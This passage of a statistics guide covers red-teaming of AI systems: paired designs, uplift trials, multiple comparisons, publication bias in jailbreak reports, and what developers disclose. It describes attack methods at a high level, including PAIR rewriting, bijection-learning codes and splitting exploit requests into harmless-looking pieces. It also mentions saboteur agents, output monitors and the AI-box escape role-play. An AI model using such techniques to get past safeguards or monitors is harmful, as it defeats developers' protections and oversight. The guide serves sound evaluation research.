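These numbers assume independent sessions, for example 140 people per system running one session each. If each person instead runs six sessions and skill varies as much as in the exercise, the team needs about 90 attackers per system, or 540 sessions on each.

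### Using the same attackers on both systems

The team needs far fewer people if everyone attacks both systems. Most of the variation in the exercise comes from differences in skill, and these largely cancel when each person's second result is subtracted from their first. The standard error of the difference is 6.7 points with the same ten people on both versions, and would be 10.7 with two separate groups of ten. Reaching 80% power would take about 35 attackers and 420 sessions in total, versus 180 attackers and 1,080 sessions with separate groups. These figures depend heavily on attacker A, so they are only a rough guide.

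Attacks can be paired in the same way. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) tests protective software for AI agents by running the same fixed attacks with and without it. It uses McNemar's test, a sign test for yes-or-no results. The test compares the number of attacks that succeed only without the defence with the number that succeed only with it, and ignores attacks that have the same outcome both times. The reduction in successful attacks was significant in 13 of 15 combinations of model and subject area. In the other two, under 3% of attacks succeeded even without the defence, so there were few for it to prevent.

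Human attackers, unlike fixed attacks, improve with practice. In the exercise, everyone attacked the old version first, so they had six sessions of practice before they attacked the new one. Suppose practice adds five percentage points to the success rate in the second round. True rates of 15% and 5% would then be measured as 15% and 10%, hiding half of the improvement. If half the attackers start with each version, practice adds 2.5 points to both averages and the difference stays at ten points. The team should assign the starting version at random so that the strongest attackers don't all begin with the same one.

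This balancing doesn't work if people carry over more in one direction than in the other. Someone who breaks the old version may find that the same trick works on the new one, while someone who starts with the new version may have no trick to carry back. Comparing only first rounds avoids this problem but gives up the benefit of pairing.

The team should also hide which version is which. Attackers may give up sooner on a system they expect to be strong, and judges may be less willing to believe that it failed.

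### The IH-Challenge test

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison by OpenAI. The researchers retrained GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, to follow an instruction hierarchy, a rule about whose instructions take priority when they conflict. For example, if the operator tells the model to keep a PIN secret, a user shouldn't be able to talk it into revealing the number. The researchers paid 127 people to attack the original model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with a monitor that checked its replies. The attackers could refine their attacks after each failure.

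The numbers of successes below follow from the published percentages.

| System | Tasks attacked | Successes | Success rate | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 271 | 98 | 36.2% | 33 |
| Retrained | 265 | 31 | 11.7% | 52 |
| Retrained with monitor | 268 | 19 | 7.1% | 43 |

Guo and colleagues give no intervals. If we treat the tasks as independent, retraining cut the success rate by 24 points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 31. Each person attacked several tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger. But even if the effective sample size were only a quarter of the number of tasks, the interval would run from about 11 to 38 points. The monitor cut the rate by a further 4.6 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 9.7 even if we treat the tasks as independent, so the evidence that it helps is much weaker.

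Attackers made more attempts against the retrained model than against the original and still succeeded less often, so an equal number of attempts would probably have shown a larger gap. But they made fewer attempts when the monitor was present, which could explain part of the last drop.

The design makes the first comparison credible. All three systems faced tasks from the same 19 types, and a program checked the results. For each combination of system and task type, the organisers set aside $30 per person assigned to it, and everyone who succeeded split the pot, which was typically $510. Splitting the pot gave people a reason to work on hard combinations and to keep successful tricks to themselves.

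However, nobody attacked the same type of task on two systems. This stopped people from reusing a trick for that task, but the test didn't pair attackers and tasks as fully as it could have. The description of the test mentions neither random assignment nor hidden system names. At ten assignments each, 127 people would have completed 1,270, but the results cover 804. If people dropped assignments that were going badly more often on one system than another, the comparison would be biased.

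The design supports the claim that retraining made these tasks much harder for this kind of attacker. The retraining used the same types of task, so the result doesn't show how large the gain would be on other types.

### Why replaying old attacks overstates the gain

The easiest way to test a fix is to replay the attacks that worked before it, but some of those attacks succeeded partly by luck. Suppose the team saves the nine winning attacks from the first exercise, and each would work 40% of the time on the unchanged system. If the team replayed all nine on that system, there is a 48% chance that three or fewer would succeed, so the team could see a drop from nine successes to three without having fixed anything.

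To avoid this, the team should replay the attacks on both versions and count only the new runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) uses a similar precaution in a test of how well a monitor can detect certain behaviours. The researchers collected 30 replies under each condition, used 18 to choose the test questions on which a change to the prompt had a clear effect, and used the other 12 to calculate the score. Using the same replies for both steps would have favoured questions where chance had exaggerated the effect.

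The team should replay failed attacks too, because a fix can create new weaknesses. Replaying only the attacks that succeeded before the fix can show improvement or no change, but not whether the fix made anything worse.

A second problem is that real attackers will respond to the fix. Guo and colleagues' retrained model resisted 100% of a fixed set of prompt injections, up from 44% before retraining. On a different set of tasks, people who could adapt their attacks still succeeded in 11.7% of them. The researchers also trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the retrained one. The attacker's success rate started low and rose throughout training, so a test that used only its first attacks would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

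Replaying old attacks is still a good way to check that known holes are closed. To estimate how much harder the system has become to break, the team needs attackers who can look for new attacks.

### Trials of whether AI helps people do harm

The same statistics apply when researchers compare two groups of people instead of two systems. Some trials measure uplift, which is how much access to AI helps someone complete a dangerous task. Few participants succeed because the tasks are hard, so the trials often provide less evidence than their size suggests.

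An early example comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave 12 teams of three people up to seven weeks to plan a fictional attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a 2023 language model. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. The average was 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one, a difference of −0.22 (p = 0.64). The 12 published scores give a 95% interval for the difference of −1.2 to 0.8.

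The researchers concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of the time could help with. No plan was scored as satisfactory, which is evidence that the task was hard. But the interval includes a gain of 0.8 points, so the results don't rule out that the models gave some help.

Three extra teams with unusual backgrounds took part, all with access to a model. The two that lacked experience with biology and language models had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third, which specialised in jailbreaking, had the highest, although its plan did not go through a review that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model. With so few teams, differences in who was on them could easily hide a moderate effect of AI.

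*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

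| Group | Participants | Completed the core tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and AI | 77 | 4 (5.2%) |
| Internet only | 76 | 5 (6.6%) |

The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI more than doubling the chance of success or cutting it by three quarters.

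The researchers expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a trial with about 75 people per group would have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and only nine of the 153 participants completed them. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people per group, by the formula above.

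Hong and colleagues got more information from partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A hierarchical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They interpret this as showing that AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase completion but may have given a modest benefit. That interpretation is reasonable, though they chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

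The result may not apply to newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) studied the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got past the task's first stage, 31 had followed a plan that could not have worked, often after bad advice from a model. Twelve of the other 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

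Computer-based tasks have already given a different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which novices could use several models together. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published trials, gives that study's result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy among 57 novices. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because answering questions on a computer requires no laboratory skill.

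Developers sometimes draw strong conclusions from much smaller trials. Reflection, which makes the open model Beam, had twenty novices write plans for a dangerous biological task, ten with access to Beam and ten with access to a rival model, Kimi K3. One person with Beam and two with Kimi scored above zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges the small sample and the outlier, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. Also, with only ten people using Beam, the share of novices who would score above zero with it could be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

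### Testing many models or kinds of harm

A team that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. If a fix has no effect on any of 20 kinds of harm, and the team tests each one separately at the 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

Rankings have the same problem. Suppose ten models are equally secure, with a true attack success rate of 15%, and each faces 60 independent sessions. The gap between the best and worst measured rates will average about 14 percentage points. Someone who then tests only the best model against the worst has picked the largest of 45 possible differences, so an ordinary p-value no longer applies.

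Breaking down a small test by category can also make a good fix look harmful. Suppose a fix cuts the attack success rate from 15% to 5% in all six categories of harm, and the team runs ten sessions per category on each version. There is about a 50% chance that at least one category will look worse after the fix.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's version is less strict but gives the same protection against false alarms. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, it is raised to match.

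*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) studies teams of AI agents with a saboteur among them. Oddly, a small model seemed to write better code when one agent had malicious instructions, but the difference was not statistically significant after Holm's correction over ten tests. The researchers still suggest an explanation, which readers should treat as a hypothesis to test on new data.

A result can also be only barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *SIR* (2026) compares ways of attacking computer-use agents on the same 50 cases, counting each case once however many attempts it took. Across nine comparisons, the largest adjusted p-value among the significant results was 0.047, and one more comparison with a weak result would have pushed it above 0.05.

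Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several laboratory tasks, because each one measures a separate skill. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the AI group did significantly better on one task (p = 0.025). Multiplying that p-value by four, the number of secondary tasks, gives 0.10. Someone interested only in that task could defensibly use the uncorrected p-value, but a reader who noticed the task because it had the smallest p-value should use the corrected one.

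Teams can limit the problem by naming one main comparison before testing and treating the rest as exploratory. They should also report how many comparisons they made, including those that found no difference. If a surprising difference matters, testing it again on new data will settle it better than any statistical correction, because the team is no longer picking it from a long list.

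## Correcting for selective publication

A team can count its own comparisons, but outsiders see only the results that someone chose to publish. Selective publication, in which some outcomes become public more often than others, can distort the public record even if every published result is accurate.

### Five filters

| Filter | What goes missing | Effect on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers announce wins | Failed attempts | Systems look weaker |
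| Developers announce resistance | Tests that broke the system | Systems look stronger |
| Researchers report their best configuration | Other settings of the same attack | The attack looks stronger than it typically is, but its total reach can look smaller |
| Bounty schemes record only valid finds | Failed attempts, near misses and duplicates | Could go either way |
| People withhold dangerous results | The most serious successes | Systems look stronger |

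Nobody can calculate a success rate from a list of bounty awards because the list omits failed attempts, and this omission makes a system look weaker than it is. A strict definition of a valid find has the opposite effect because it excludes near misses, such as the nine partial successes in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers bounty programme.

People often have a good reason to withhold results, since publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions would help anyone who wanted to use it. But withholding them means that the successes that matter most are missing from the public record.

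Publication biases in opposite directions don't reliably cancel out. Suppose every campaign against a system has a 10% chance of success, attackers publish only their successes, and developers publish only campaigns that found nothing. If attackers run 200 campaigns and developers run 20, the public will see about 20 successes and 18 failures, an apparent success rate of 53%. If developers run 200 and attackers run 20, the public will see about 2 successes and 180 failures, or 1%.

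An early example of selective publication is the AI-box experiment. In this role-play, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, and both players kept the transcript secret. Yudkowsky's page about the experiment described two games, both wins, but he later disclosed three more, one win and two losses. The page therefore showed two wins out of two when the full record was three out of five.

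### What a publicised success shows

Suppose someone announces that an attack on a new system worked, and a reader wants to know whether such attacks succeed 20% of the time or 2%. If there was only one try, the announcement favors the higher rate with a likelihood ratio of 10.

Now suppose fifty people each tried once and only a winner would have spoken up. The reader hears of a success unless all fifty failed. With *n* silent tries and a true success rate of *p*, the probability of hearing about a success is

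1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in fifty tries is almost 100% when *p* is 20% and 64% when *p* is 2%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. A reader who began with even odds on the two rates should put the probability of the higher rate at 91% if the announced success came from a single try, but only 61% if it came from fifty.

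| Possible silent tries | Likelihood ratio for 20% over 2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 1.02 |

Readers rarely know how many people tried. A reader who thinks one try and fifty tries are equally likely before seeing the announcement should use a ratio of 1.8. This is much closer to the figure for fifty because an announcement is more probable when many people tried, so it is also evidence that they did.

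A lack of reported successes is also hard to interpret. If we knew that fifty people had tried and that any winner would have reported it, hearing nothing would favour the 2% rate by about 25,000 to one. But if there is a 50% chance that nobody tried, the ratio drops to 1.4 to one.

Sometimes failures do become public, only less often than successes. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give a general formula for this case. For any given true rate, the probability that a published report contains a particular result is

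(chance of publishing that result × its ordinary probability) / (average chance of publishing a result)

Suppose people publish every success and a tenth of failures. If the true success rate is 20%, the share of published reports that describe a success is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 71%. If the true rate is 2%, the share is 17%. A success in a randomly chosen published report therefore favors the 20% rate over the 2% rate by a likelihood ratio of 4.2, instead of the 10 it would be if people published every result. If people never published failures, every report would describe a success whatever the true rate, and the ratio would be 1.

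### What survives selection

Selective publication makes a reported success weaker evidence of an attack's success rate, but it doesn't affect red teaming that only looks for a weakness. If other people can reproduce an attack, the attack is possible, however many people failed before someone found it.

Reproducing a reported success matters more when there may have been many unreported attempts, because each attempt was also a chance for the judge to mistake a failure for a success.

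New runs of the announced attack also give an unbiased estimate of how often it works, as long as the person rerunning it reports every run. If the attack succeeds in 6 of 20 new runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 15% to 52%. This interval applies only to this attack. People chose to rerun it because it had worked once, so its success rate can't represent attacks in general.

### The winner's curse and the best configuration

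The winner's curse is an idea from auctions that Thaler (1988) credits to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who described it in 1971. Their hypothesis, which *On Competitive Bidding* quotes and models, is that the highest bidder for an oil field tends to be a company that has overestimated the field's value. This can happen even if the companies' estimates are right on average, because the auction selects the highest one.

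A researcher who tests many versions of an attack and reports the best one makes the same kind of selection. Suppose 36 versions all have a true success rate of 15%, and the researcher tests each on 100 prompts. The best of them would score about 23% on average, by luck alone. Testing that version again on new prompts would remove this bias.

Real versions also differ in how well they work. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, May 2026) measured these differences for two attacks on small open models, using 100 prompts from HarmBench. In the first attack, PAIR, one model repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the target's replies. The paper tested nine configurations of PAIR, combining three sets of instructions for the rewriting model with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The second attack, bijection learning, uses examples to teach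 the target a secret code and then sends the request in that code. The paper tested 36 configurations of this attack, varying how many letters the code changed and how many examples the target received.

| Attack and target | Best configuration | Average configuration | Prompts that any configuration broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
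| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The best configuration's success rate overstates what a typical configuration achieves and understates what an attacker could achieve by trying them all. Maple and colleagues propose reporting all three figures, along with the gap between the best and the average as a share of the best. That share is 0.43 for PAIR on Mistral and 0.80 for bijection learning on the same model. Because the share varies, two attacks can rank differently by average than by best rate. An attack with a best rate of 80% and a share of 0.8 would average 16%, while one with a best rate of 50% and a share of 0.2 would average 40%.

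But the average depends heavily on which configurations the researchers include. Fifteen of the 36 bijection configurations never worked on Mistral, and leaving them out would raise the average from 16% to 27%. The configuration that did best on all three targets left all 26 letters unchanged, by the paper's definition, so the model received the request uncoded after one or more examples. On Mistral, no configuration that used a code succeeded on more than 28% of prompts. The 81% therefore probably reflects how readily Mistral answers these requests anyway.

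The last column of the table also mixes two effects, since trying every configuration gives the attacker both more variety and more attempts. Maple and colleagues conclude that different configurations break different prompts. But after three rounds of PAIR on Mistral, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of prompts. If their successes were independent, at least one set would have succeeded on 93% of prompts, but the observed figure was 88%. Running the best set three times might have done as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

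### Do published attacks work when other people run them?

If luck inflated many published success rates, new runs of the same attacks would tend to produce lower ones. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system in which AI agents read a paper about a jailbreak, write code for the attack and check the code against the paper. The system re-implemented 30 published attacks, 22 of which had official code. The researchers then ran each attack on the same benchmark and target model as the original paper, with the same judge where practical. Most of the targets were GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old.

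The reproduction broadly succeeded. The new success rate was higher than the published one for 14 attacks, lower for 14 and equal for two. On average it was 0.26 percentage points higher. The typical gap in either direction was about six points, and 24 of the 30 attacks were within ten points of the published rate. The largest decrease was 16 points and the largest increase was 20.

The average gap makes the published results look slightly better than it should. When a first attempt fell more than ten points short, Fang and colleagues had a second AI agent look for errors and correct the code, but they didn't do the same when an attempt scored too high. The second agent's work on six attacks reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which raised the average for all 30 by nearly two points. In the case with the largest gain, the new version also retried failed requests more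 persistently than the original. Even allowing for this, there is little sign that the published rates for these attacks were mostly luck.

The study can't show that the published settings were typical, because it copied the setting in each paper's main results table. If an attack's best configuration is truly better than the others, its published success rate will reproduce well but still overstate what the average configuration achieves.

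Researchers also choose which target models to report. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with a single judge. One attack succeeded on 100% of requests to Qwen3 14B, 94% of those to GPT-5.1 and none of those to GPT-OSS 120B. A paper that reported only one of these models would give a misleading impression of how well the attack works.

### How other fields estimate what is missing

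*The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme possibility in which no effect exists anywhere, journals are full of the 5% of studies that found a significant one by chance, and the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers. Nobody can count the hidden studies, but Rosenthal showed how to calculate the number needed to overturn a conclusion.

Let *z* be a study's estimate divided by its standard error. If *k* published studies have *z* values that add up to *S*, the number of hidden studies needed to make the combined result non-significant is about

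*S*² / 2.7 − *k*

For five studies with a *z* of 2 each, the formula gives 100/2.7 − 5, or about 32. It assumes that the hidden studies found no effect on average. If researchers hid studies because the results were disappointing, those results would tend to point the other way, and fewer than 32 studies would be enough.

A funnel plot can show signs of missing studies by plotting each study's estimate against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the true average and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, so the points form a funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap.

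Sterne, Sutton and colleagues warn in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* that a lopsided funnel plot can have causes other than selective publication. In red teaming, for example, a small exercise might use experts while a large one uses volunteers, so the small one would find more weaknesses even if everyone published everything. Plotting success rates can also make the funnel lopsided when no results are missing, because the usual standard error is smaller when the rate is close to zero.

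Selection models estimate how the chance of publication depends on the result. They need more than a count of successes and failures, because the same counts can fit different success rates equally well. For example, a public record of nine successful campaigns and six failed ones implies a success rate of 60% if people publish everything. If they publish failures only a tenth as often as successes, the six failures represent 60, and the success rate is 9/69, or 13%.

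*Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges, 1992) corrects for selective publication using each study's p-value. Its model assumes that the chance of publication changes in steps, for example at a p-value of 0.05, and that the true effects follow a bell curve. If there are far fewer results just above 0.05 than the curve predicts, this suggests that some are missing. The model estimates the size of the steps together with the average effect and how much the effects vary.

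Andrews and Kasy also describe a method that uses replications. If there is no selection, a high original result followed by a low replication should be as common as the reverse. Any imbalance shows how strongly publication favours high results. To apply this to attacks, suppose researchers rerun many published trials once each, and find 20 published successes that fail the second time and two published failures that succeed. They would estimate that people are ten times as likely to publish a success as a failure. This requires the researchers to report every rerun, including those that confirm the original.

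These methods need many studies. In the example, the estimated factor is ten, but with only 22 mismatched pairs its 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 88. Andrews and Kasy applied their method to replications of 18 economics experiments and estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as others, though their standard error implies that the factor could be as low as about 12. For studies of minimum wages and employment, they estimated a factor of only about three for results showing that minimum wages reduce employment. Selection varies too much between subjects for anyone to correct jailbreak results with a factor from economics.

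A common convention is to avoid funnel-plot tests when there are fewer than ten studies. The medical review *Occupational therapy improves functional recovery and reduces delirium in critically ill adults* left them out for this reason. McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2016), in *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, recommend caution with selection models too, because the estimates can depend heavily on the models' assumptions. They advise using the models to see how the estimate changes under different kinds of selection, rather than to produce a single corrected number.

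### Bounds when there are only a few reports

With only a few reports, a reader can ask how many unseen failures would change the conclusion. If *s* of *n* published campaigns succeeded, the number of unseen failures that would bring the success rate down to *t* is

*s*/*t* − *n*

Suppose all three published campaigns against a system succeeded. The table shows how the success rate and its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval depend on the number of unpublished failures.

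| Unseen failures | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 7 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 27 | 10% | 2% to 27% |
| 297 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

The reader then has to judge which row is plausible. If anyone can attack the system for free, there could easily be 297 unseen failures. If the developer invited only four teams, there can be at most one unseen failure, and the success rate is at least 75%.

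The same check works for claims of resistance. If a developer reports 20 campaigns that found nothing, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 14%. If the developer left out two successful campaigns, the true record is 2 of 22 and the bound rises to 26%.

When several exercises each report a rate, a formula by Copas and Jackson limits how far selection could have shifted their average. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, explain and extend it. If all the exercises are about equally precise, the worst case is that people published only the highest results. When the published share is *q*, the average is then too high by

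σ × φ(Φ^(−1)(*q*)) / *q*

where σ is the standard deviation of the results before selection, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ^(−1)(*q*) is the point with a share *q* of the curve below it.

Suppose five exercises report an average success rate of 30%, and σ is 10 percentage points. If five more exercises are unseen, *q* is 0.5 and the bias is at most 8 points, so the true average is at least 22%. With 20 unseen exercises the lower limit is 16%, and with 45 it is 12%.

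The original bound assumes that more precise studies are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. Hu and colleagues show that some common selection models break this assumption, and they calculate bounds for a wider class of models. Both versions use bell curves, which fit poorly when success rates are close to zero. The analyst also has to choose σ, because a few selected results usually understate how much all the results vary.

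Mathur (2024) offers a simpler check in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*. If studies with favourable, significant results are three times as likely to be published as other studies, an analyst can correct for this by giving the others three times the weight. In the worst case this ratio is infinite, so the analyst drops the favourable, significant studies and averages the rest. If the conclusion still holds, this kind of selection can't explain it.

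In one of Mathur's examples, 99 trials suggested that a different needle halves the risk of headache after a lumbar puncture. The 68 of those trials without a significant benefit still showed a 29% reduction, which supports the finding. In another example, cancer drugs appeared to slow the disease, but the benefit disappeared in the worst case. The method can work with only a few studies, and Mathur applied it to a set of eight.

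Dropping the favourable studies and averaging the rest can't work if every published study is favourable, as is often the case with jailbreaks. A reader who has seen only successes can only ask how many failures might be missing.

### Registration, logs, replication and deposit

Registration means announcing a test before running it, including who will attack, how many campaigns they will run and what counts as a success. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, considers that registering trials in advance can substantially reduce publication bias. Registration helps even if some teams never publish, because outsiders can tell how many results are missing.

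The earlier example of fifty tries shows how much a registry can change the conclusion. On its own, the announcement of a success favoured the 20% rate over the 2% rate by 1.6 to one. If a registry lists all fifty tries and the other 49 failed, the full record of 1 success in 50 favours the 2% rate by about 2,000 to one.

A registry of campaigns doesn't show what happened within each one, so the team also needs a log of every attempt, including abandoned ones. In the prompt injection competition, for example, the success rate among attempts that participants submitted for judging was four times the rate among all attempts. A log also deals with the best-configuration problem, and Maple and colleagues point out that this takes little extra work, because researchers have usually run the other configurations already. The log is most reliable when the testing platform records attempts automatically,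 since people may forget or leave out their failures.

Independent replication is the best check on whether a particular attack works, and it is possible even if nobody registered the original test. It can't reveal failed attacks that were never made public. A failed replication can also be hard to interpret, because the paper alone may not be enough to reproduce the attack. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions that their system wrote from the paper alone with versions it wrote with access to the official code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the difference was 49 points. Authors who want a fair replication should share their code, at least privately. Replicators should pick attacks at random or rerun all of them, because choosing only the ones that look doubtful would introduce a new selection bias.

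Confidential deposit is for results too dangerous to publish. The team gives the full logs to a trusted body, such as a government institute, and publishes only the number of campaigns and successes. The public can then use the success rate without learning how the attacks work. The team can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files. Anyone who later gets access to the files can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has changed them.

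A team that deposits its results after a test can still leave out the ones it doesn't like. It should therefore register the test beforehand and agree to deposit every result. The body that holds the logs should check some of the successes and failures itself, since outsiders can't, and should have no financial interest in whether the system looks safe.

If a team can adopt only one of these measures, registration with a commitment to publish the counts is probably the best choice for estimating a success rate. It takes few resources, reveals nothing dangerous and gives readers the number of tries, which they usually lack when a success is publicised. Replication is more useful to someone who only needs to know whether an announced attack is real.

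## Reporting the result and its uncertainty

A registry can show outsiders how many campaigns took place, but to judge a campaign they also need to know how the team ran it. The team can usually describe this on one page, and should do so during the test because some details are hard to recover later. Even Nguyen and colleagues, who study how scoring changes success rates, concede that the thesis behind their paper doesn't fully specify which replies each judge received.

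### A minimum report

| Item | What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | System version, kind of harm and quantity estimated | No test can show that a system is "safe", only how it fared against certain attacks |
| Attackers | Number, experience and how the team recruited them | The result applies only to similar attackers |
| Access and budget | Interface, settings, active safeguards, and hours, queries or money per attacker | More attempts or better access can raise the success rate |
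| Unit of trial | Reply, prompt, session, attacker or campaign | The number of independent trials depends on it |
| Results | Successes and trials for each attacker | One person may account for most of the successes |
| Judge | Definition of success, who or what applied it, and both error rates | False positives can make up much of a low success rate |
| Stopping rule | When the team planned to stop and when it did | Stopping at the first success inflates the rate |
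| Interval | Range, method and the unit it treats as independent | The ten-attacker interval is 8% to 26% by session, but 4% to 41% after allowing for attackers |
| Positive control | The known-vulnerable system and how often the attackers broke it | Without one, a clean result may only mean that the attackers were weak |
| Exclusions | Every run the team left out, and why | In a small test, one run can move a bound by ten points |
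| Withheld material | What is missing, why, and who holds it | Readers can then tell a secret from an oversight |

The results for each attacker are the most valuable line in the report, because readers can use them to calculate the overall rate, the share of attackers who succeeded, the intra-class correlation and their own interval.

Kaur proposes a longer form for tests that find nothing, with 22 fields for each kind of harm. It covers several of the items above and adds statistical ones, such as the smallest difference the test was designed to detect. It has no separate fields for the attackers' background, the judge's error rates, the stopping rule or exclusions, although Kaur recommends registering the sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance.

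A small exercise will not supply the data for every reporting field, although Kaur writes that a laboratory already holds these data when it evaluates a model. Data from the ten attackers narrowed the intra-class correlation only to between 0.25 and 0.94. Measuring success rates against a positive control and an acceptable system takes extra campaigns. Another field covers how far the test prompts are from each kind of real use, including real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with.

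A small team should write "not measured" in such fields, or show the result under different assumptions. Suppose a campaign finds nothing, and the team assumes that the campaign would break 10% of acceptable systems. The likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.56 if the campaign would break half of all unsafe systems, and 0.11 if it would break 90% of them. Reporting both ratios shows readers how much the result depends on the missing control.

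Kaur also warns against calculating a Clopper-Pearson interval from an effective sample size, which is usually a fraction rather than a real count of trials. The 4% to 41% interval for the ten attackers uses an effective sample size, so the team should call it approximate and print the raw counts next to it.

### What developers disclose

Kaur searched nine public documents about frontier models for exact counts of harmful results and of trials, and found both for only one measured outcome. It is probably the Claude 2 result of 4 flagged prompts out of 328, since that document was among the nine. Kaur found no description in any of the documents of how strongly the trials were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary and gives no breakdown by document, so it is better evidence that these omissions are common than of exactly how common they are.

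*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) checked which results were available for a selection of models. All of them had capability scores and 70% had an attack success rate after one attempt, but only 20% had a rate after 100 attempts. The models weren't a random sample, and some of the available figures were partly estimates. Still, the figure most relevant to someone worried about persistent attackers was missing for most of these models.

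Documents that three developers published in the second half of 2026 differ widely in what they disclose about red teaming.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes several outside tests in detail. In one, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, a rate of one per 25 hours is still plausible. Trajectory Labs also reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was permitted work on fixing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into harmless-looking requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying critical steps.

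The number of successes is therefore zero, four, ten or eleven, depending on the definition. Anthropic's count of zero is right for the claim that nobody got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. A company worried about attackers who combine models would care more about the count of four. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, but that is a judgement, which it could test by giving the same testers only the weaker model. Because the card describes the sessions, readers can choose the definition that fits their question.

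The card also gives exact counts for prompt injection. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself and in 1 of 1,653 runs that a safety filter passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the two rates comparable. But with only five successes, even if the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the older model's rate extends from about one-sixtieth of Fable 5.1's to eight times it. The filter also redirected mostly coding tasks, so the two models were tested on different work. Readers can see how little the comparison shows only because Anthropic published the counts.

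Anthropic reports uncertainty less consistently. It gives a margin of error for some results, such as a 94.67% rate of harmless replies to harmful requests, plus or minus 0.73 points. It gives none for a test in which the model refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6%. That test ran each of 61 prompts ten times. The margin on the 90.3% would be about 2 points if all the runs were independent, and about 7 if the ten runs of each prompt always had the same result. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone whether the 6.7-point gap between the models is real or noise.

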